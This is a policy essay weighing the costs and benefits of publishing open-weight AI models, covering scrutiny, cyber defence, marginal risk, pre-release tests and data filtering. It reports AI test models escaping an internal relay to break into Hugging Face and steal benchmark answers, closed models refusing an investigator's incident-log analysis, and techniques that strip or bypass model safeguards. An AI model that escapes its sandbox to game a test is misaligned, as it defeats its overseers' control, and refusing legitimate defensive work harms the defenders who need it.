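Open-source software is the usual precedent. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises the legal scholar Peter Swire's 2004 argument that public code helps defenders more than hackers, because software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and news of a flaw prompts programmers to correct it. Correction can be slow, as it was for the Heartbleed bug, but that bug was eventually fixed.

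The first half of the argument carries over well to AI. People who have a copy of a model can test it as often and as harshly as they like, without reading its weights or getting the developer's permission. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that independent testers found Chinese open models much easier than American models to hijack or to talk out of their safeguards, and that several of the Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Their developers had little reason to publicize these flaws. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) adds that researchers anywhere can check an open model against an agreed standard, so rival governments would not have to take each other's word for the result.

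The second half applies poorly to models. A programmer who finds a bug in a library can point to the faulty line and propose a better one, but nobody can point to the weights that make a model write insecure code. The usual repair is therefore more training, which takes computing power and may change other behaviour too. Artzi points out that volunteers can donate their labour to a software project, but training a model also requires a lot of money for hardware and energy. As a result, outsiders report faults in open models more often than they repair them.

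Once a model is repaired, users must still replace their old copies. The same is true of downloaded software, but much of it updates itself, and its owners usually want the repair. Whether a model's users want the repair depends on whom the flaw harms. A company has good reason to replace a model that writes insecure code, but a fraudster has no reason to replace one that drafts convincing scam messages, and the developer can't reach the fraudster's copy. By contrast, a developer that runs a closed model on its own machines can change the safeguards for everyone at once.

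Scrutiny is therefore a good argument for release where the main danger is to the model's own users. These users can also protect themselves without changing the model. DoorDash, a delivery company that signed the letter and uses Chinese open models, told a congressional inquiry that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and surrounds the model with overlapping checks (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Scrutiny is a much weaker argument where the danger is what users might do to other people, because publishing a flaw in a model's safeguards helps the developer build a better successor but also shows everyone how to misuse the copies already in circulation.

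### The Hugging Face intrusion

The signatories assume that attackers will have powerful AI whatever any one developer does. They argue that defenders therefore need models that are similarly powerful and will work on hostile material. The best evidence for this argument came from an incident in the weeks before the letter.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left out the filters it uses in its products. The models could install software packages through an internal relay but had no other link to the outside. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in the relay, moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access, and guessed that Hugging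 Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face and took the answers from its production database.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same events from the victim's side, before the company knew who was responsible. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines that process datasets. The intruder then stole credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events.

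They first gave the log to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part of that work". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, without sending any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

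This episode is strong evidence that a closed model can fail a defender during an attack. It doesn't show how often open weights help attackers, because the attacker here was a pair of closed models inside OpenAI. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, although it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that nobody has run a controlled comparison, so it's unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

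A developer could also meet the same need without publishing anything. OpenAI has a Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. Commey also suggests an emergency mode that providers switch on for identified responders, or a private copy of a vetted model that a defender keeps on its own premises. Trusted access deals with the refusals, but the defender still has to send the stolen credentials to an outside company. A private copy deals with both problems. Either way, someone must decide in advance who counts as a defender. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.2 without approval.

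The letter's signatories say that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to attackers'. Open models come close but don't quite meet that standard. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face, perhaps because reading the record of an attack is easier than inventing one. The institute also estimated that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices as low as DeepSeek's let small organisations afford serious security testing, but they also make serious attacks affordable for small-time criminals.

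### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders depends partly on factors such as whether attackers would have obtained it anyway and whether they can use it. Publication helps defenders only if a remedy exists and they can spread it without too much expense or difficulty. Most of the examples below come from Shevlane and Dafoe's paper.

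| Weakness | Remedy | How the remedy spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates |
| A lock system in which any tenant's key reveals the master key | New locks | One building at a time |
| Employees who trust a familiar voice on the telephone | New habits, or software that screens calls | One workplace at a time, with some loss of convenience and privacy |
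| A virus that resists vaccines | Possibly none | It may not |

Advocates of openness in AI borrowed many of their arguments from computer security, where the first row is typical. Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI more often resembles the later rows, because AI can imitate people and so exploit social habits that nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publication in AI will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They were writing in 2020, mainly about research papers and text generators. Today's models can find flaws in software and also help write the patches, which strengthens the defenders' side in computer security. But a patch protects nobody until people have tested and installed it, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats the familiar objection that an attacker needs only one successful exploit.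 It also cites an early poll of experts that leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Giving defenders the same model wouldn't help much, because testing, manufacturing and distribution slow them down. The evidence is thin, as he admits in asking for tests before release to settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that found attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. Still, the reasoning follows directly from Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, and the letter doesn't answer it, as all its examples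 of defence concern computers.

Even in computer security, the outcome depends on who would get a similar model if the developer kept this one private. Commey's paper turns this into a simple model. Suppose that a group without access has a constant rate λ of finding a substitute, whether by theft, by distillation or by waiting for a rival's release. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so immediate release raises its expected capability at that date by

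gain = q · e^(−λt)

where q measures how useful the capability is to the group. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other route, so their rate is close to zero. If the capability is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), the gains are as follows.

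| Group | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 1 | About 1 |

In this example, release helps defenders more than state agencies, because the agencies would probably have found a substitute anyway. It gives the most help to people who could never have found one. At one year, the defenders' advantage over state agencies disappears if the capability is less than 78% as useful to defenders as to attackers (e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78). Commey chose the rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

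The calculation helps show where Amodei disagrees with Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) objects that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears were never customers. The objection is fair for a hostile state with its own laboratories, but it doesn't hold for a lone criminal, who can use only what somebody else has published or agreed to sell.

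The argument from defence is strong for a model whose main dangerous skill is finding software flaws, provided that similar models are already easy to get, but weak for a model that could help start an epidemic. General-purpose models make the choice harder because one set of weights may contain both skills, and publishing the weights releases both unless the developer can first remove the knowledge that could help start an epidemic.

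### Control and the concentration of power

People who hold a copy of a model can keep using it whatever happens to its developer. Customers of a closed model can lose access through a business decision, a dispute or a government order. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, was suspended in June 2026. The American government evidently takes this risk seriously for its own systems. Commey describes a national-security memorandum from the same month that requires agencies to make sure no vendor can disable or substantially change their critical systems on its own.

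Holding a copy of a model also has practical advantages. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists working with data that must stay on the premises, working without a reliable internet connection, and serving languages that commercial developers neglect. Brookings adds running machines such as rescue drones, which can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre. Airbnb told the congressional inquiry that closed models offered it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility".

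The larger argument is political. If a handful of companies own all the best models, they decide who may use AI, for what and at what price. Brookings warns that they could also shape regulation to keep out competitors. Releasing weights takes away their control over access. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) observes that this prevents gatekeepers from abusing their position, but also gives access to everyone a responsible gatekeeper would have turned away.

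A person who has the weights of a large model may not be able to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together for Kimi K3, according to Commey, which is far more than a small hospital could run. The hospital can rent the model from any of several competing hosts, which protects it against a single supplier that raises prices or closes its account. But it must then send its patients' data to somebody else's computers, so it still depends on the owners of data centres, though not on the model's developer. Smaller open models avoid this problem because they run on ordinary machines, but they are usually less capable.

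Open weights also protect people only from losing the model they already have. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nobody can take that model away, but it will fall behind unless Moonshot or someone else keeps publishing better ones. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the congressional inquiry it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The committees conducting the inquiry accused Beijing of seeking this kind of long-term dependence. Few others could supply better models, because training a leading model takes even more computing power than running one. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* reports that the leading Chinese open-model laboratories constantly complain of a shortage of computing power.

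Krikorian thinks the contest has already moved to the software around a model, which stores a user's history and determines what the model may read and do. A company could run an open model and still find it hard to leave the product built on it. Open weights therefore take power from companies that own models but leave much of it with those that own chips, data centres and popular products, including several of the letter's signatories.

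### Research and competition

Perhaps the simplest argument for releasing weights is that they support academic research. Most independent interpretability research depends on open weights, and Artzi, a professor at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for university research, including his own. Open weights have also helped more people build models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads from its platform in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, while industry's share of development fell from around 70% to 37%. These are the platform's own figures, and a download doesn't prove that anybody used the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the same platform, calls downloads only the closest available proxy for use.

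The economic argument for releasing weights is that competition lowers prices. When a developer publishes its weights, any company with suitable machines can sell access to the model, so the price tends towards the cost of the computing. According to a Mozilla report cited by Business Standard (2026), GPT-4-level performance cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, and costs about $0.40 today. Mozilla credits much of the fall to open models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's, which forced competitors to cut their prices in 2024. Better chips and more efficient methods would have made AI cheaper anyway, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall is due to openness.

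Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much customers could still save by switching to open models, using data from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens there, although they cost six times as much on average and open models usually matched their test scores within months. Nagle and Yue calculated the savings for customers who had paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. The total for OpenRouter in 2025 was between $104 million and $146 million. They scaled this up to the whole market and reached a preferred estimate of $24.8 billion, about 70% of what customers spent.

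Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter, but the main reason for caution is the method. It counts a customer's choice as a loss whenever the test scores favour the other model, and customers may care about reliability, trust or the trouble of switching. OpenRouter's own data suggest that they do. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and that customers tended to keep closed models for their most valuable work. Nagle and Yue themselves describe the $24.8 billion as the value that customers implicitly place on things other than price and test scores, which is a better description than "savings".

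Customers have since moved towards open models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren's account of the congressional report. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, because they can switch models unusually easily. But OpenRouter's records also leave out everyone who runs an open model privately.

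Global figures are less certain. Mozilla says open models account for roughly a third of use and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report but gives open models' share of tokens as 20%. Both organisations campaign for openness. The 20% and 4% figures are close to what Nagle and Yue found for 2025, so Mozilla may have combined a newer figure for use with an older one for revenue.

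The price of tokens is also only part of the cost of using a model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on finding software flaws, points out that organisations that run their own models pay for machines, engineers and testing instead of access. A cheaper model that raises more false alarms can cost more overall. There is also little direct evidence of wider economic benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) infers them from studies of open-source software and open science, but Artzi's point about training costs casts doubt on that comparison.

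It is also unclear who will keep paying those costs when others can use the models for free. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of what it costs a developer, so companies that publish weights must be hoping for some later advantage. They may stop publishing once they gain that advantage or give up hope of it. The congressional committees want a national programme that would give American developers of open models public computing power and lawful access to leading closed models for training. The Manhattan Institute instead proposes that closed laboratories publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests, in exchange for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security.

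## The case for withholding weights

Lower prices, privacy and competition are reasons to publish almost any model. The argument for withholding weights applies to far fewer models, because it depends on what a particular model could help someone do. It rests on five premises:

1. The model gives people real help in causing grave harm.
2. Its safeguards do not survive once other people hold the weights.
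3. The developer cannot undo publication.
4. The people who would misuse the model cannot get the same help elsewhere.
5. The added harm outweighs the benefits.

If all five are true, the developer should keep the weights private. Nearly every open-weight model, even a harmless one, has removable safeguards and permanent copies, so these aren't reasons to withhold a model that could do little damage. Most of the disagreement is over how much a given model helps attackers, what they could use instead, and how to weigh harms against benefits when nobody can measure either well.

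### Whether a model gives real help

A model gives real help if people can use it to do harm that they couldn't otherwise have done, or to do harm much faster or more often. OpenAI sets a threshold of this kind in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

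CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security company Mindgard got one of Moonshot's Kimi models to produce instructions for explosives and chemical weapons. This is good evidence that the model's refusals were weak, but not that a novice could follow the instructions successfully, which would also take materials and practical skill. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that fertiliser sellers and companies that make DNA to order can block an attack even when a model has helped to plan it.

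The same article's judgment that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage is out of date for computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Hacking is comparatively easy to test, because researchers can build a target and see whether the model breaks in. The evidence is weakest for epidemics, which could be the worst harm, because nobody can run the equivalent experiment and developers rely on substitutes such as written questions about laboratory work.

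### What a developer loses by publishing

A company that runs a closed model can monitor requests, filter them and ban users. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and closed their accounts. AISI notes that all these measures require control over access to the model, so a developer can't impose them on people who run their own copies.

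The only remaining safeguard is the safety training the developer built into the weights, and people can reverse much of that cheaply. Wallace and colleagues made a version of an OpenAI model that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. Hugging Face has more than 8,000 listings under a search term for models whose refusals have been removed. Many are variants of the same few models, and plenty of people have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. But anyone who wants such a model can find one without having to remove the refusals themselves.

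People trick closed models into misbehaving too, so the difference between open and closed models is partly one of degree. But only the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards once it is in use.

Publication is also permanent, because a developer can delete its own upload but not the copies other people have made. A developer that withholds a model by mistake can publish it a month later, having lost a month of benefits, but it cannot reverse a mistaken release. This is a reason to wait whenever a short delay is likely to reveal something important about the danger.

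A published model can also become more dangerous as people train it further or connect it to better tools. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that comparing a model with its rivals at release doesn't establish how much harm it could eventually cause. Hacking skills, however, become less dangerous as defenders patch the flaws a model can find, so the permanence of released copies is a stronger objection to releasing models with biological knowledge than to releasing models that can hack.

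### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought the idea into the debate over open models with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected that many earlier studies showed that an open model could help people cause harm, but not that it helped more than existing tools such as a search engine. In their framework, an assessor first describes a threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of the risk the model adds.

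The comparison can be written as

R = Σ (p_i − q_i) · H_i

N = R − B

where p_i is the probability of harm i if the developer publishes the weights, q_i is its probability if the developer withholds them, and H_i is the size of the harm. R is the marginal risk, and B is the value of the benefits that people would lose if the developer withheld the weights. If N is positive, publication does more harm than good.

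The benefit of publishing a model, like the danger, depends on what is already available. If a similar open model exists, publishing another adds little of either. A developer therefore can't easily argue both that its model is harmless because others are just as good and that the world urgently needs it.

Here is an example in which every number is invented.

| Harm | Chance if withheld | Chance if published | Size of the harm | Added expected harm |
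|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wave of attacks on hospital computers | 20% | 23% | $500 million | $15 million |
| A deliberately started epidemic | 0.010% | 0.012% | $10 trillion | $200 million |

The marginal risk is $215 million. If the benefits are worth $120 million, N is $95 million and the developer should withhold the weights. But if publication raises the chance of an epidemic only to 0.011%, the added expected harm from an epidemic falls to $100 million, N becomes −$5 million, and the developer should publish. The decision depends on a difference of one in 100,000 in the chance of an epidemic, which no existing test can detect.

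People who agree on the formula can therefore still disagree about the decision. AI Frontiers would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. In the example, that means leaving the epidemic out of the calculation until somebody can show that the model makes one more likely. One of the article's concerns is that the opposite policy would make people dependent on a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". A more cautious person would include a rough guess for the epidemic, because leaving it out amounts to guessing that the added risk is zero. I think the cautious approach is more consistent, but it lets whoever supplies the guess determine the answer.

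### When every step looks small

A comparison with models that are already available can also hide a growing danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a disastrous attack is 1%, and that developers approve any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. After ten such releases the chance is

1% + 10 × 0.2% = 3%

If developers judge each release only by how much risk it adds to that of the models already available, every release could pass the test while the total risk triples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound in this way, and Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the marginal one.

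Something similar happened with hacking ability in the summer of 2026. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June. CAISI then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was better. By September GLM-5.3 had taken the lead. Moonshot and Z.ai could each have pointed to a recent open model not far behind their own.

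The step-by-step comparison has some justification. A developer deciding on the tenth release can't withdraw the previous nine, and withholding its own model would only keep the risk at 2.8%. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, which can let the total risk keep growing. A fixed ceiling on total risk would prevent this, but only if every developer observed it. If one developer holds back and a rival publishes an equally capable model, the public loses some benefits and is no safer.

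For this reason Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want shared standards that set stricter conditions for release as models become more capable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* instead bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them gets the most intensive tests, and one that is well behind gets light ones. This saves effort, but it has the same weakness as the marginal test. As closed models improve, an open model that would once have needed intensive tests qualifies for light ones, although it is no less dangerous.

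### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years. Wallace and colleagues, who tested it before its release, thought developers of open models had relied too much on measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests, since attackers can alter the model. They therefore acted as attackers themselves, assuming technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the ability to build such a model from scratch.

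They removed the refusals from the larger of the two gpt-oss models, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High".

In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. It generally did better than the open models, though often only slightly. Its clearest lead over them was on a new test of questions that scientists with doctorates wrote about 52 laboratory procedures they had used and that were not online. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory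 procedures.

In cybersecurity, training gpt-oss on 264 practice challenges made little difference. It remained behind o3, and no model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

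OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase biological risk.

The researchers probably overstated what gpt-oss would add to existing open models, because they didn't give those models the same harmful training. Their comparison with o3 makes gpt-oss look less dangerous, because for the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by trickery. Real attackers would usually get less, and OpenAI could ban them. The researchers also acknowledged that they might have underestimated gpt-oss, since they didn't try restoring the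 hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

The tests are still good evidence that gpt-oss added little danger in 2025. They are weaker as a precedent, because a small margin over rivals is reassuring only if the rivals are safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that on one of the biology tests, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules and against a baseline that keeps changing. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

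### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

A year later the evidence on hacking looked different. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights after about two weeks of further safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control those tools.

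Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The tests compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders since April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the main figures. On a set of Google Chrome vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in none.

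Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might, in isolated environments. In about a day of work, with less than an hour of human attention, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version built an attack from two publicly known flaws, with $20.40 in computing charges and 20 minutes of a researcher's time.

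GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. It refused plainly malicious requests, but simple techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tests did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards. Open weights explain only part of this. The 64% figure came from a technique that needs no access to the weights, so a closed model with equally poor training would have failed too. The 100% figure came from an altered copy of the model, and nobody outside Anthropic can make such a copy of Claude. Other developers released altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

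Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people about a free competitor, but others found much the same. Kumari reports that CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, about four months behind the American frontier. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

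Z.ai had itself reported a wider gap, with GLM-5.3 scoring 54.4% and Mythos 5 scoring 78.0% on one test of building attacks. Mythos 5 is newer than the Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison, so the two companies' results don't conflict.

GLM-5.3 therefore satisfies the first three premises for computer crime. It probably satisfies the fourth, at least for criminals who couldn't get access to Mythos and whose best alternative was a weaker open model. The fifth is unresolved, because Anthropic tested the model's abilities in a laboratory and didn't measure how many attacks it caused. Simulated networks also often lack the active defenders of real ones. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities help people secure their systems. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* judged that the release had lent credibility to both sides of the debate.

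### Testing first or reacting to harm

Someone can oppose publishing a particular model without wanting to ban open weights. In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who probably don't operate as legitimate American businesses. He worried more that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights.

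Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and the model's own tendency to misbehave. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

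Some defenders of openness would accept part of this. AI Frontiers suggests that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a written account of the developer's decision. It is harder to decide what should happen to an open model that does badly on the tests, and Amodei doesn't address this in his July statement. A closed developer can respond by adding filters, but an open developer may have no remedy except to withhold the weights. A neutral test could therefore restrict open models much more than closed ones in practice.

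In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects that open weights will eventually prove unsustainable, but argues that safety advocates shouldn't campaign against them before serious harm occurs. This is partly because he thinks the public resists preparing for disasters and then reacts strongly to the first small one, so advocates should use their influence only where waiting for a small disaster would be too late. He thinks this applies to a hostile superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. With criminal hacking, he expects damaging attacks to provoke a government response long before the internet collapsed.

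Alexander thinks bioterrorism would also give some warning. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and that governments will act after the first deaths. He concedes that bioterrorism might be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody attempts an attack in between.

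If attempts occur at random, at an average rate of r per year, and t years pass between AI giving mild help and giving catastrophic help, the chance of no attempt in that period is e^(−rt). With one attempt every two years and a period of one year, that chance is about 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. At two attempts a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 14%. These rates are invented, but even 14% is high for a disaster on that scale. An attempt might also fail to serve as a warning, since investigators may never learn that the attacker used a private copy of a model.

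Another problem for Alexander's argument is that a government could stop new releases after a first attack but couldn't retrieve the models already in circulation. Waiting for an attack as a warning therefore works only if those models can't be used for a much worse one. His argument is also about how campaigners should use their influence. A developer deciding whether to publish its own model doesn't need to win a political fight, so it can accept his advice and still withhold the weights.

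### Removing dangerous abilities before release

If developers could publish a model without its dangerous abilities, they could keep most of the benefits of release. The simplest approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Someone who removed the model's refusals would then find little hazardous knowledge in the model.

The results depend on how thoroughly the developer filters. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had achieved little, perhaps because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

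More thorough filtering has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection against an attacker who already has the right documents. The models were also small by the standards of 2026.

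Developers can instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model, or train it to resist alteration. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on such methods, though they note that critics have found them either easy to circumvent or damaging to useful abilities. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) mentions a recent paper that found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering.

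Another approach is to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate module. The developer labels the hazardous training text and arranges the training so that the model stores what it learns from that text mainly in one group of weights. The developer then deletes that group before publishing the model. Unlike filtering the data, this method lets the developer keep a complete model for vaccine researchers and other approved users. Amodei cited research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as possibly promising. However, some hazardous text will escape the labels, and outsiders can train the published model on hazardous text of their own.

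Both filtering and modules work better for biology than for hacking. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to grow a virus, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one. A developer can at least avoid giving an open model the kind of extra practice at finding vulnerabilities that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, but that would make the model less useful to the small security teams Z.ai wanted to help.

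## Withholding technical details and test results

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to decide how much to tell people about it. Besides the weights, the developer can withhold four kinds of information.

| Information | Examples | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer built the model | Its size and architecture, the training data and the training methods | Rivals who want to copy the model, and researchers who want to explain or repeat its results |
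| How much computing power the training took | The number of arithmetic operations, the kind and number of chips | Rivals planning their own training, and regulators whose rules start at a threshold |
| How well the model performs | Test scores, prediction errors, results for unreleased models | Customers, forecasters and rivals |
| Which dangerous tasks the model can do | Results on hacking or biology tests, the prompts that got past its safeguards | Governments and defenders, but also people looking for a weapon |

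OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but not its training data, while Anthropic published a long report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model few people could use.

### OpenAI's change of policy

When OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, including code. About three weeks later, they were privately discussing when to stop. Elon Musk, who was helping to fund OpenAI, had received an email criticising its openness, with a link to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, and forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied on 2 January 2016. He wrote that in the essay's scenario, where AI improves very suddenly and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware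 to build the unsafe one.

Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

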